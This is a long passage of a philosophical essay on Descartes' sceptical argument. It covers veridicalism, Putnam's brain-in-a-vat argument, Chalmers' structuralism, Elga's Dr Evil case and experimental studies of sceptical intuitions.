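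Both sides agree that the victim does not know that there is a fire and is not to blame for his ignorance. More care would not have helped him, so it would not protect us if we were in his position. But if he is also reasonable, a sceptic who showed that we are no better off than he is would have shown that we lack knowledge, not that our beliefs are unreasonable.

The first step leaves open what a person in the good case knows. Suppose two juries hear, in the same words, that the suspect was in Cleveland. One hears it from honest witnesses, the other from friends of the suspect who invented the alibi. The second jury does not know that the suspect was in Cleveland, however carefully it listened. The first jury may still know it, unless the sceptic can give it a reason to think that it is no better placed than the second.

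## Whether a perfect illusion is an illusion at all

We judged that a deceived Descartes does not know he is by a fire, most obviously because there is no fire. Some philosophers reply that if the illusion is complete and orderly enough, his belief that there is a fire is true, and nobody has deceived him about it. David Chalmers calls this view veridicalism. If it is right, the first step fails, and I could be in Descartes' position and still know that there is a fire in front of me.

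We can't dismiss the view by saying that the victim's beliefs are false by definition. Chalmers (2018), in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, supposes only that an evil demon produces all our sensory experiences, which leaves open whether our beliefs would then be false.

### Tom and the paper flowers

The American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma argued in "Descartes' Evil Genius" (1949) that the evil genius tries to deceive us and fails. In his story, the genius first turns the world of a young man called Tom into paper, including his flowers and his girlfriend Milly. Tom finds out, because he knows the difference between flowers and paper. The genius then does away with the flowers, Milly and the paper, leaving nothing, but gives Tom all the experiences he would have had in the ordinary world. He smells the flowers and kisses Milly as he always did.

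Tom suspects nothing, so the genius whispers doubts in his mind and finally tells him that the flowers are an illusion. It explains by placing them in front of a mirror. The flowers in the mirror are a "thin" illusion, which the genius can see but not touch or smell. The flowers in front of the mirror are a "thick" illusion. The genius can see, touch and smell them, but it finds nothing there when it uses a sense that human beings lack, which Bouwsma calls "cerpicio". Tom answers that the genius does not mean what people mean by "illusion" or "flowers", and that the things people call flowers are still there.

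Bouwsma's argument comes to this:

1. People call something an illusion in contrast to the real thing, and they tell the two apart by looking, touching, smelling and so on.
2. No amount of looking, touching or smelling would reveal anything wrong with Tom's flowers.
3. So Tom's flowers are not an illusion in the sense that people give the word, and he is not deceived.

The conclusion follows only if an illusion must be something its victim could discover. Chalmers sympathises with Bouwsma's conclusion but rejects this premise, because we can make perfect sense of an undiscoverable illusion even in ordinary language. This seems right. Suppose a forger copies a museum's painting, burns the original and dies without leaving any evidence. The copy now in the museum is a forgery, although nobody can find out. Bouwsma could reply that people do detect other forgeries, whereas no human being ever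 detects an illusion like Tom's. But once we have learned a word from cases we can check, we can apply it to undetectable ones too.

Bouwsma's own story also counts against him. Tom learned the word "flower" from real flowers, before the genius destroyed them. When he says there are flowers on the table, he presumably means things of that kind, and there are none.

The blog post *Bouwsma* (2019), which quotes much of the story, suggests that a sceptic who contrasts illusion with reality relies on our already being able to tell them apart, and that this ability undercuts the sceptic's doubt. We probably need to have recognised some illusions, such as paper flowers, to understand the word "illusion", but it does not follow that we can recognise every illusion.

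Even if an illusion had to be discoverable, Bouwsma's reply would not rule out a temporary deception. Suppose the genius intends to bring the real flowers back next week and let Tom compare. Tom will be able to discover the illusion then, so it counts as one by Bouwsma's standard, but he cannot discover it today. A sceptic can ask how I know that I am not in Tom's position now.

### Putnam's brain in a vat

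Putnam reached a similar conclusion in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) by asking what makes a word or an image refer to one thing and not another. An ant crawling over sand may happen to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, but it has not drawn him, because it has never had any contact with him. Putnam thought words, too, need some causal connection with the things they refer to.

This leads to content externalism, the view that what our words mean and what our thoughts are about depend partly on our surroundings. Putnam had supported it with the example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical from H₂O. When people there say "water", they refer to that other liquid, even if everything seems to them as it does to us.

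Putnam then imagines a universe that contains only brains in vats and the computers that give them their experiences. No one has ever lived outside a vat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains, he argues that the brains cannot think that they are brains in vats. His argument has these steps:

1. A word refers to things of a certain kind only if there is a suitable causal connection between people's use of the word and those things.
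2. The brains' use of the words "brain" and "vat" has no such connection with real brains and vats.
3. So when one of them thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking about real brains and vats. Its words may refer to the brains and vats that appear in its experience, or to the electrical impulses or parts of the program that produce those appearances.
4. It is not a brain in a vat in any of these senses, so its thought is false.
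5. If I am not a brain in a vat and I think "I am a brain in a vat", my thought is false too.
6. So "I am a brain in a vat" is false whenever anyone thinks it.

The same view of reference suggests that the brains are mostly right about their surroundings. If a brain's word "tree" refers to whatever part of the program gives it experiences of trees, then the brain is "right, not wrong", as Putnam puts it, to think there is a tree in front of it. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, following Donald Davidson, gave the comic example of a brain that seems to say it is eating tofu. The brain must mean something like "I am connected to such-and-such a sector of the hard drive", which is true.

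Chalmers thinks that content externalism supports this conclusion less than it appears to. A causal connection may be necessary for reference but not sufficient. A real chemical process led chemists to use the word "phlogiston" for a substance they believed burning things gave off, but the word did not refer to that process or to anything else. A brain's word "tree" might likewise refer to nothing, and its belief about the tree would then not be true. Chalmers adds that it is hard to construct Twin Earth cases for words such as "three", "see" and "philosopher". If their meaning does not vary with the speaker's surroundings, Putnam's argument gives no reason to think that a brain is right when it thinks "I am talking to three philosophers."

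#### From a false sentence to a fact

Putnam's conclusion is about a sentence and doesn't settle whether I am in a vat. A brain in his universe could follow the six steps, correctly conclude that its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false, and still be in a vat.

To close this gap I need a principle such as "My sentence 'I am not a brain in a vat' is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat." The philosopher Anthony Brueckner pointed out in 1986 that the meaning of this seemingly trivial principle depends on who states it. When a brain in a vat states it, the principle is about whatever the brain's words refer to. I need the principle as it is meant in English, and it seems I am entitled to assume that I speak English only if I am already entitled to believe that I am not in a vat.

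Crispin Wright tried to do better in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (1992). He reasoned that in my language "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats, as long as the phrase means anything, but in the language of someone who has always been in a vat it does not. So I do not speak that language, and I am not in a vat. Bob Hale objected that comparing the two languages already assumes the conclusion. A brain in a vat can truly say that "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats, because it uses the phrase with the same meaning both times, but it cannot truly say that the phrase refers to something else in its own language. I can therefore use Wright's second premise only if I do not speak the language of a brain in a vat, which is what he set out to prove.

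Brueckner later took a more favourable view of such arguments. He said that knowing that my word "tree" refers to trees, if it refers to anything, is part of understanding my own language, whatever language it is and whatever I am. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that I can know that such a principle is true without knowing *which* truth it expresses. This reply is convincing against someone who already doubts which language they speak, but it comes close to implying that I do not know what I mean.

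#### Knowing what I mean

Ted Warfield accepts that I do know, and builds his argument on it:

1. I think that water is wet.
2. A brain in a vat could not think this if its world contained only the brain and whatever keeps it going.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat in a world like that.

I can know the first premise just by reflecting on what I am thinking, and the second by considering cases like Twin Earth. Neither seems to require me to look at the world, so Warfield thinks he has not assumed what he wants to prove.

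But this method would prove too much. The encyclopedia gives the example of Garrison, who thinks that Donald is clueless. On a common externalist view of names, nobody could have this thought unless Donald existed. If Garrison can know by reflection alone that he is having it, he can deduce that Donald exists without investigating the world. This is absurd, so the entry concludes that if content externalism is true, reflection cannot tell us everything about what we are thinking. Putnam's argument then faces a dilemma, because the more our thoughts depend on our surroundings, the less clear it is that we can know what we are thinking without knowing something about those surroundings.

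The entry defends a more modest use of Putnam's idea. In addressing the argument to me, the sceptic says I know that having a body rules out being a brain in a vat, and so concedes that I can think about brains in vats. But if Putnam is right about reference, someone who has always been in a vat can't think about them, so this concession implies that I have not always been in one. This reply works against a sceptic who uses that scenario, but the sceptic can choose another.

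#### Scenarios that escape Putnam's argument

Suppose scientists removed my brain last night and put it in a vat. I learned the words "brain", "vat" and "tree" in the ordinary way, and too little time has passed for their meanings to change. If I think "I am a brain in a vat", I am right, and if I think there is a tree in front of me, I may be wrong. Many philosophers, including Wright, have raised this objection to Putnam's argument. Putnam excluded such cases by supposing that everyone has always been in a vat, but a sceptic has no reason to accept this restriction.

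The argument may also not apply to a lifelong victim if the sceptic describes the deception in different words. Chalmers thinks that beings in a computer simulation can coherently think that they are in one, since "computer" applies to anything that does a certain job, whatever it is made of. In the undergraduate thesis *Having Hands, Even in the Vat*, Burns (2010) also argues that content externalism cannot rule out that we are simulated minds, although it can help to show that simulated people would still have hands.

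Descartes' own scenario also seems to escape Putnam's argument. An evil genius's victim has a mind and experiences of his own, from which he can learn the words "mind", "cause" and "experience". Nothing in Putnam's argument then prevents him from thinking, while he is being deceived, that a powerful mind causes all his experiences.

### What tables are made of

In the film *The Matrix*, people live in a computer simulation that they take for the real world. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) treats this scenario as a claim about the underlying nature of reality, made up of three smaller claims: that physical processes are computational at bottom, that our minds are separate from these processes but interact with them, and that beings outside our space and time created the physical world. Any of these would be surprising, but none implies that there are no tables. The discovery that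 tables are mostly empty space did not show that tables don't exist, and Chalmers thinks that learning they are made of computer data wouldn't show it either.

Chalmers developed this position in *Reality+* (2022). In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he describes its three main theses: if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real; we can't know that we are not in a simulation; and we can live a good life in one. So he concedes that we can't rule out being in the position of the evil genius's victim, but denies that this threatens our ordinary knowledge.

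#### The argument from structure

In his 2018 paper, Chalmers argues for the first thesis from a theory about physical concepts called structuralism. On this theory, to say that something has mass is to say that it has whatever property plays a certain role. Roughly, the property makes things hard to accelerate, makes them subject to gravity, and normally causes certain experiences of heaviness. Consider "There is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me." Chalmers rewrites it like this:

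∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3)

In words, there is an object x, a quantity φ that plays the role of mass in kilograms, and a quantity ψ that plays the role of distance in metres. The object's value for φ is 2, and the value of ψ between it and me is 3. The formula does not specify what φ and ψ are in themselves, so they could be numbers that a computer stores and updates. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if the roles involved only logic and mathematics, almost any world with enough objects would satisfy such formulas. Chalmers therefore includes causes, laws and links to experience in the roles.

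His argument then goes as follows:

1. Every physical claim is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. If a positive claim about structure is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a simulation that models that world in full.
3. So if a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in the simulation.

The second premise is plausible because a simulation copies the causal pattern of what it simulates. Just as a fire warms a room in the ordinary world, the data for a fire change the data for a room in the simulation, and the person inside feels warmer. Chalmers extends this to an evil demon who keeps track of a whole world in its mind. The fire is then a pattern of the demon's ideas, but it still heats the room and burns paper.

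Chalmers' view also answers the worry about luck in the first step, where the evil genius's real fire had no effect on Descartes' experience. Here the pattern that counts as a fire regularly causes experiences of a fire, so if Chalmers is right, the victim's belief is true, and not just by luck.

One might object that this erases the difference between a thing and a simulation of it. The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, while a computer simulation of it may run on circuits that weigh a few grams. Chalmers replies that "mass" refers to whatever plays the mass role in *our* surroundings. A simulated building lacks that property if we are not in a simulation. But if we have always been in one, what we call mass is a computational property, and the Empire State Building still has a mass of 331 million kilograms.

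We may therefore be right to say that there is no fire in front of Descartes, in our sense of "fire", and still be wrong to infer that he has a false belief. Grace Helton, an American philosopher, notes that critics have accused content externalists of changing the subject here. Someone who asks whether she knows that she is on a train does not want to hear that she is on something a brain in a vat would call a train. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, thinks that structuralism can avoid the complaint if "train" in English applies to anything that runs on tracks and carries passengers. But Chalmers' reply about the Empire State Building relies on content externalism, so the complaint still applies to part of his view.

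#### Where the objects are

The strongest intuition against Chalmers may be about space. When I believe a table is in front of me, I seem to believe that something is at a distance from me, not just that something plays a role. Chalmers admits that we may have such a conception of space, and that beliefs involving it would be false in a simulation. But he argues that modern physics suggests they are false anyway. Distance depends on a frame of reference in relativity, and space is not fundamental in some theories, yet we still say that people are six feet tall.

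Jonathan Vogel argues that distance in ordinary space differs from its counterpart in a simulation in important ways, including what is possible and what causes what. Chalmers answers that we could discover similar oddities in our own universe without concluding that it had no space. This reply shows that ordinary beliefs about distance can survive a good deal of surprising physics, but not that they could survive anything that preserves the pattern of causes. The dispute depends on how much of our ordinary idea of space we would give up before saying that there was none, and our ordinary use of the word "space" probably does not settle this.

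#### Whether it solves the problem

The American philosopher Yuval Avnur raises a different objection in *Veridicalism and Scepticism* (2023). He grants for the sake of argument that there are tables in all these scenarios, but says the sceptical problem remains. The sceptic said that since I could be a brain in a vat, I do not know that there is a table in front of me. Chalmers can say that I do know there is a table, but he must admit that I do not know whether it is a computer simulation or an idea in a demon's mind. Avnur thinks these are two ways of describing the same ignorance, since in both cases I do not know what is causing my experience of a table.

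Avnur illustrates this with an invented word, "tabby", which means whatever causes our table experiences, as long as it plays the causal role of a table. A sceptic can accept that she knows there are tabbies. She has learned nothing about the world by inventing the word, and Avnur thinks Chalmers tells us nothing more about the world when he says we know there are tables.

Avnur argues that this differs from ordinary scientific ignorance. People once knew that there was water without knowing that it was H₂O, and nobody would call them sceptics. But they could investigate what water was. If I can't rule out that a demon or a machine produces all my evidence, I can't find out by experiment what tables ultimately are, since the demon or machine could have planted the result. Avnur compares my position to that of someone who learns that other people have minds but is told that minds need not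 be conscious. That person has not solved the problem of other minds, because they were worried about consciousness.

Avnur is right that a large ignorance remains. But the first step was that Descartes does not know there is a fire in front of him. If Chalmers is right, Descartes does know this, and can also know that the fire will burn his paper. A sceptic who accepts this conclusion can still make the serious claim that we do not know the ultimate nature of fires, but has given up the more startling claim that nobody knows there are any.

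#### Scenarios that escape Chalmers' argument

Chalmers' argument does not cover other people's minds, and he does not claim that it does. Helton imagines a brain in a vat whose simulated friends and colleagues are programs that look up each response in an enormous table. They behave exactly like people but have no thoughts or feelings. Something may smile and laugh without feeling joy, even if running on tracks and carrying passengers is enough to make something a train. The victim might therefore know that there is a fire but not that anyone is sitting beside it. Helton argues that this loss of knowledge is greater than it looks, because much of what we believe about politics, religion, art and history depends on there being other minds.

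Susan Schneider argues in *Illusory World Skepticism* that a deceptive simulation remains a sceptical threat even if simulated things are real. She imagines a malevolent being, Pandora, whose simulated world does not reliably match the world outside it. People in this simulation would be badly wrong about the outside world. They might still be right about their own tables, since a belief about a simulated table can be true whether or not the outside world contains anything like it.

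The argument also fails if there is no pattern behind our experiences. Chalmers accepts that if they were orderly by sheer coincidence, our ordinary physical beliefs would be false. He would rule this out because it explains nothing, whereas other hypotheses explain our experiences well. He thinks that any scenario that reasonably explains them must contain enough structure to make many of our beliefs true. But the evil genius might explain them without that structure. Suppose it wrote a list of all Descartes' experiences in advance and now just reads down the list. One entry is a fire and a later one is ashes, but the first does not cause the second, just as a fire in one frame of a film does not cause the ashes in another. It is hard to see what in this scenario would play the role of a fire.

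The victim captured only last night is also a problem for Chalmers' argument. Chalmers says this person still has many true beliefs, such as that Paris is in France, so the scenario does not put everything in doubt at once. But he is wrong about what is in front of him, and Descartes' example was a fire in front of him. Chalmers acknowledges that sceptics may be able to use such limited scenarios to cast doubt on all our beliefs one at a time. They can therefore keep the first step without settling what a lifelong victim knows.

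## The second step: from his case to mine

When I ask how I know that I am not in Descartes' position, it is easy to run two verdicts together. One is that Descartes does not know there is a fire if the evil genius is deceiving him. The other is that he does not know there is a fire even if he is awake and looking straight at a real one. The first step supports only the verdict on the deceived Descartes. The sceptic also needs the verdict on the waking Descartes, as we can see by writing out the argument in full:

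1. Either the evil genius is deceiving me or it is not.
2. If it is, I do not know that there is a fire in front of me.
3. If it is not, I still do not know that there is a fire in front of me.
4. So I do not know that there is a fire in front of me.

Nobody will dispute the first line, and the second just applies the first step to me. But nothing we have said about a deceived Descartes supports the third.

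Without the third line, I can reach only a weaker conclusion. If I cannot tell whether the evil genius is deceiving me, then I cannot tell whether I know that there is a fire. But I may still know it, just as a nervous student may remember a date even though she cannot tell whether she is remembering or guessing. To get from "I cannot tell whether I know" to "I do not know", the sceptic could add the KK thesis, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Haddock, in *Disjunctivism, Skepticism, and the First Person*, says that contemporary epistemologists reject this thesis, but he thinks they misunderstand it and defends his own version.

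### The best position anyone could be in

Stroud thinks Descartes can generalise from his evening by the fire because nobody could be better placed to learn about the world through the senses. But this reasoning works only if it starts from the conclusion that the waking Descartes lacks knowledge. A man whose experiences all come from the evil genius is in about the worst position for learning about his surroundings, however good it seems to him. We can't infer from his ignorance that people who are better placed are ignorant too. This is easy to miss because Descartes describes the evening as it seems to him, and that description fits whether he is awake by the fire or deceived by the genius.

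We need the same care when we move from one person to another. In *Skepticism about the Internal World*, Byrne writes, "What goes for Descartes goes for the rest of us, of course." This is true of the waking Descartes. If he is awake, attentive and close to the fire but does not know that it is there, I am no better placed to know about mine. But the ignorance of the deceived Descartes extends to me only if something is deceiving me too.

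Stroud recognises the gap. He separates two claims about dreaming:

- You lack knowledge of your surroundings if you are dreaming.
- You lack knowledge of your surroundings if you do not *know* that you are not dreaming.

Stroud thinks the weaker claim is undeniable, but it has no consequences for Descartes when he is awake. The stronger claim does, because it makes his knowledge of the fire depend on his knowing that he is awake. Stroud argues that anyone who accepts this condition will find it impossible to meet, and that the sceptic then wins.

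Stroud defends the condition by arguing that we seem to impose similar ones all the time. Suppose I say that there is a goldfinch in the garden, and my only reason is that the bird is yellow. Canaries are yellow too, so I do not know that it is a goldfinch unless I can rule out a canary. Or suppose I have taken a drug that can make me see my bed covered with leaves. I then know what is on my bed only if I can rule out a hallucination. Like a dream, a hallucination would deprive me of knowledge even if there really were leaves on the bed. In both examples I have to know that the troubling possibility is false, and its simply being false is not enough. Descartes seems to ask for nothing more when he asks how he knows that he is awake.

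These examples give the stronger condition less support than they appear to. Someone who has taken a hallucinogenic drug has a particular reason to distrust what he sees, and someone who has noticed only a bird's colour can look again at its beak and wings. We do not ordinarily ask a birdwatcher who has done this to prove that she is awake. Stroud sees this difficulty and tries out several general principles, close to what philosophers call closure, that might explain why we must rule out the canary. He concludes that if we followed a principle strong enough to cover dreams, nobody would know anything about the world. His main evidence for the stronger condition is that it seems natural to us when we read Descartes. That is some evidence, but we have to weigh it against how natural it seems to say that people know when their fires are lit.

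### A friend in the room

Suppose Descartes is awake, the fire is burning, and a friend is watching him. Someone asks the friend whether Descartes knows there is a fire in the room. The friend answers that of course Descartes knows, because he is looking at it.

The sceptic has to set this verdict aside, and it is not obvious how. The friend has the facts right, because in this story there is a fire. He may not have thought about the evil genius, but if we tell him about it, he can answer that it is not deceiving Descartes. Light from the fire is reaching Descartes' eyes, and Descartes would notice if someone put the fire out, so he is not right by luck, as the Duke of Devonshire was in his dream.

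The sceptic might object that the friend is relying on his own knowledge of the fire, which is just as doubtful as Descartes'. But the friend's verdict could be true even if he had no right to give it, just as my neighbour may speak Greek even if my only grounds for saying so are a rumour.

The objection also counts against the sceptic's first step. We judged from outside that the deceived Descartes does not know there is a fire, using details about him in the story. We have just as much information about the waking Descartes. If we can use this kind of information in one case, we can use it in the other, and then by ordinary standards the waking Descartes knows there is a fire and the deceived one does not.

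A better reply is that people who already have the answer are too quick to say that someone else "knows" it. A teacher with the answer sheet may give a pupil credit for a lucky guess, and perhaps the friend, who can see the fire, is being generous to Descartes in the same way. This is a fair warning, but the teacher can find out whether the pupil guessed by asking for his reasons. Descartes has the same reasons for his belief as anyone else looking at a fire. The sceptic must therefore show that those reasons are not good enough even when Descartes is not being deceived, which is what the stronger condition was supposed to do.

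Now the friend asks, "Do *I* know that there is a fire?" He judged Descartes by comparing what Descartes believed with what he himself saw in the fireplace. When he tries to judge himself in the same way, he looks at the fireplace and finds that he is right. But he came to believe in the fire by looking at the fireplace, so he has only repeated himself and has nothing separate to check his view against. He would have got the same answer if the evil genius had been deceiving him.

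Another observer cannot help him because, as Stroud points out, other people belong to the external world as much as tables and chairs do. If the friend takes his doubt seriously, he can no longer be sure that there is a man in the armchair, even though he started by saying that Descartes knew about the fire.

The friend's doubt does not change anything about Descartes. If Descartes knew that there was a fire before the friend began to worry, he still knows it now. The doubt makes the friend unwilling to say that Descartes knows, but it gives him no reason to say that Descartes does *not* know. So the first-person question alone leaves the friend not knowing what to say, and the sceptic must add something like the stronger condition to reach a denial of knowledge.

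### Asking the question for oneself

The friend would never have reached this point by thinking only about Descartes. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1975, about a central argument of the *Meditations*, that "each person must administer it to himself in the first person". Haddock applies the point to the whole book. He imagines three books written for different purposes. The first is meant to teach readers about its author, as an autobiography is. The second is meant to teach them about everyone, as most contemporary work on knowledge is. The third is meant to get each reader to think, "I am like this." Haddock places the *Meditations* with the third.

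This matters to the sceptic because, in the other two kinds of book, I can read that Descartes was once unsure whether he was dreaming, or that everyone in a certain condition lacks knowledge, without wondering about myself. In a story about someone else, the storyteller also tells me which case he is in, but I have no storyteller to tell me which case I am in.

Haddock thinks the first-person character of the question can also be used against the sceptic. Suppose I say, "I see that there is a fire." The sceptic points out that people can say this when there is no fire. Haddock replies that the sceptic is thinking about someone who uses the sentence, when the task was to use it. He argues that when I use it for myself, I am just saying that there is a fire, in a way that reveals this to be true, and not describing a person who may or may not be seeing something. He bases this on Anscombe's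 view that the word "I" does not refer to anyone, which goes against most recent work on the subject.

Even if we grant that view, I can have the doubt without looking at myself from outside. Descartes remembers being convinced that he was by the fire when he was asleep in bed. Both "I was wrong then" and "I may be wrong now" are first-person thoughts.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The deceived Descartes is imaginary, so I might wonder how seriously to take the suggestion that I am like him. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), describes a case in which the victim really exists. Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, and Dup is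 reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup if he does not surrender. Dr Evil knows that the Force never sends misleading messages. Should he surrender?

Dup has the same apparent memories as Dr Evil of growing up as an evil mastermind. If Dr Evil tells himself that he is Dr Evil and that what happens to Dup is not his problem, Dup tells himself the same thing. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

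Elga derives this from what he calls Indifference, the principle that similar predicaments deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. He defines a predicament as being a particular person at a particular time in a fully specified possible world. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and nobody could tell them apart from the inside. So if Dr Evil knows that there are *n* duplicates, his credence that he is the original should be 1/(*n* + 1). This is 1/2 with one duplicate and 1/100 with ninety-nine.

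#### Elga's argument for equal odds

To defend the principle, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al is asleep, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Al knows the plan in advance. He and the duplicate wake up with indistinguishable experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

1. His credence that the coin landed heads should be 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the toss.
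2. If he then found out that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the researchers made the duplicate regardless of the toss.
3. If he found out instead that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 10 per cent.

The last two claims imply that Al must give the same credence to "tails, and I am Al" as to "tails, and I am the duplicate". Al's total credence in tails is 90 per cent, so each of these gets 45 per cent. For the second claim to hold, "heads, and I am Al" must then get 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads, and I am the duplicate". So Al's credence that he is Al is 45 plus 5, or 50 per cent.

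The third claim is controversial. Elga supports it by changing the story so that only one of the two men wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes up can work out that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says he should not conclude from his memories of being Al that the coin landed heads. Whoever woke up would have those memories however the coin landed, so they are no evidence about the toss.

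#### Weatherson's reply

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accuses Elga of confusing uncertainty with risk. A bet on a fair roulette wheel involves risk, because we have good reason to give each number a particular probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, because we have no good reason to choose any exact figure. Weatherson thinks Al is uncertain, in this sense, about who he is. He suggests representing Al's opinion by a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Al can use the same range for "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate", so he treats them alike without giving each a probability of one half.

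Weatherson then rejects the third claim about the coin. A man who wakes up in the coma story learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he is uncertain whether he is Al, he may become uncertain about the coin too. Weatherson compares this to a race in which Mack picks one of six horses by rolling a fair die. Jane knows nothing about the horses. Before the race, she gives each number on the die a probability of one in six. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and she no longer has a definite probability for either.

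We can check how closely the third claim depends on the conclusion. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al, before he learns anything more. When he learns that either it was heads and he is Al or it was tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should become:

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)]

This equals 10 per cent only if *a* is one half. If *a* is 0.9, it is 50 per cent. So anyone who doubts that Al should divide his credence equally has the same reason to doubt the third claim. Elga's case for that claim then depends on how odd it would be for the man who wakes up to feel relieved. That does seem odd, but not odd enough to establish an exact number.

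Weatherson also shows that Indifference has strange results when there are infinitely many duplicates. If each has a serial number, the principle implies that I should give every number the same credence, which must be zero. Yet I am certain that I have some number, and under a standard rule of probability my credences in the separate numbers should add up to that certainty. He counts this as good evidence against Indifference but not as a refutation, because some theorists reject the rule.

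His proposal would not help Dr Evil much. Someone whose probability of being Dup ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 is no more justified in ignoring the threat than someone for whom it is one half. Another of Weatherson's points would help more. On Timothy Williamson's view of evidence, Dr Evil may have evidence that Dup lacks, even though everything seems the same to both of them, whereas Elga assumes that their evidence is the same.

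#### Why Descartes is not Dr Evil

Descartes knows only that an evil genius *could* be deceiving him. He has received no message about a duplicate, and Elga's principle does not apply to a mere possibility. The good case and the bad case are two different ways the whole world might be, so they are not similar in Elga's sense. Elga explicitly rejects the stronger principle that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence. That principle would require me to be as confident that I am a brain in a vat as that I am not, which he calls absurd. He thinks we can reasonably give such a hypothesis very little credence even if our evidence does not rule it out.

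In a story by the American philosopher Hartry Field, a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Elga thinks that if the man is confident that some of those brains have experiences just like his, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and that if there are very many, he should be confident that he is. The man has the positive reason for doubt that Peirce asked for and Descartes lacked.

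There is only one Descartes, and he is asking what the world around him is like. Dr Evil is asking which of two people he is, and he could know everything about the moon, the Earth and the laboratory and still have to ask that. Talk of a good case and a bad case can obscure this difference, because it suggests that there are two men and that I must work out which one I am. The fact that I could not tell my situation from a victim's does not give me a probability of being a victim unless I also have some reason to think that there are victims.

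The sceptic can accept all this, because the argument is about what I know, not what is probable. If I hold one ticket in a lottery of ten million, I should be almost certain that it will lose, but many people would say I don't know that it will. In the same way, I may be right to think it very unlikely that the evil genius is deceiving me and still not know that it isn't.

### Whether untrained people feel the pull

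So far the second step has relied on what seems natural to say when we think about Descartes. In *Metaskepticism*, Nichols, Stich and Weinberg (2001) note that philosophers often assume the same things will seem natural to everyone. They quote Stroud, who writes that scepticism "appeals to something deep in our nature", and Colin McGinn, who guesses that every culture has its sceptics. They argue instead that such intuitions vary with culture, social class and education. According to *The Skeptics*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think this variation would undermine the sceptic's argument, which relies on intuitions about what knowledge requires.

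In their experiments, participants read short stories and said whether a character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. In one story, Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He does not know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. A large majority of Western participants said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, while a majority of East Asian participants said that he really knows it. If the groups did not really differ, a difference this large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. Participants from the Indian subcontinent were also more likely than Westerners to say that Bob knows. The researchers suspected that philosophy courses might have an effect too, either by teaching students the expected intuitions or by driving away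 those who do not have them.

Bob's story is not a sceptical scenario, so it is only indirect evidence about the evil genius. The cultural differences may also not be real. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich themselves said in a companion paper, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), that the question was still open, and when Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated several of their comparisons in 2015, he did not find the differences.

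Turri, in *Skeptical appeal*, tested an argument with the same form as the sceptic's. In his first experiment, 607 adults in the United States each read one of eight short stories. In half of the stories, an office worker called Maxwell has left his car in space C8, and his assistant remarks that thieves sometimes steal cars. Maxwell either looks out of the window or just thinks for a moment. He then says either that his car is in C8 or that nobody has stolen it. The other stories are about a woman called Michelle, who has visited the same zoo exhibit every day for ten years and has always seen a jaguar there. She concludes either that today's animal is a jaguar or that it is not a leopard, and she does this either by looking at it or while resting at home. Turri asked whether the character knows this or only believes it. The two sets of stories gave similar results, so he combined them.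 The table shows how many participants denied that the character knows:

| | Positive belief (the car is in C8; the animal is a jaguar) | Negative belief (the car is not stolen; the animal is not a leopard) |
|---|---|---|
| The character looks | 20.9% | 27.3% |
| The character does not look | 42.6% | 71% |

Turri ran a second experiment, with 305 new participants, to find out whether the leopard was an especially troubling possibility. Michelle was at home in every version. When she had always seen a jaguar, 53 per cent denied that she knew the animal was a jaguar, and 66.7 per cent denied that she knew it was not a leopard. When she had *never* seen a jaguar there, 71.8 per cent denied that she knew it was not a jaguar. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Turri concludes that people are biased against negative beliefs reached by inference, and that sceptics exploit this bias.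 "The evil genius is not deceiving me" is a negative belief, and I cannot confirm it by looking.

Some of the reluctance is reasonable, because Maxwell has not seen his car since the morning and thieves do steal cars. The effect of the wording is harder to defend. If Maxwell knows that his car is still in C8, he can easily work out that nobody has driven it away. Yet 57 per cent of participants credited him with knowledge when the belief was positive, and only 29 per cent when it was negative, on the same evidence. No participant contradicted themselves, since each read only one story, but Turri's wording must have affected at least one of the two figures. This should make us more cautious about the feeling that I obviously do not know that I am not deceived. It does not show that the feeling is wrong, because a bias can lead people to a true answer.

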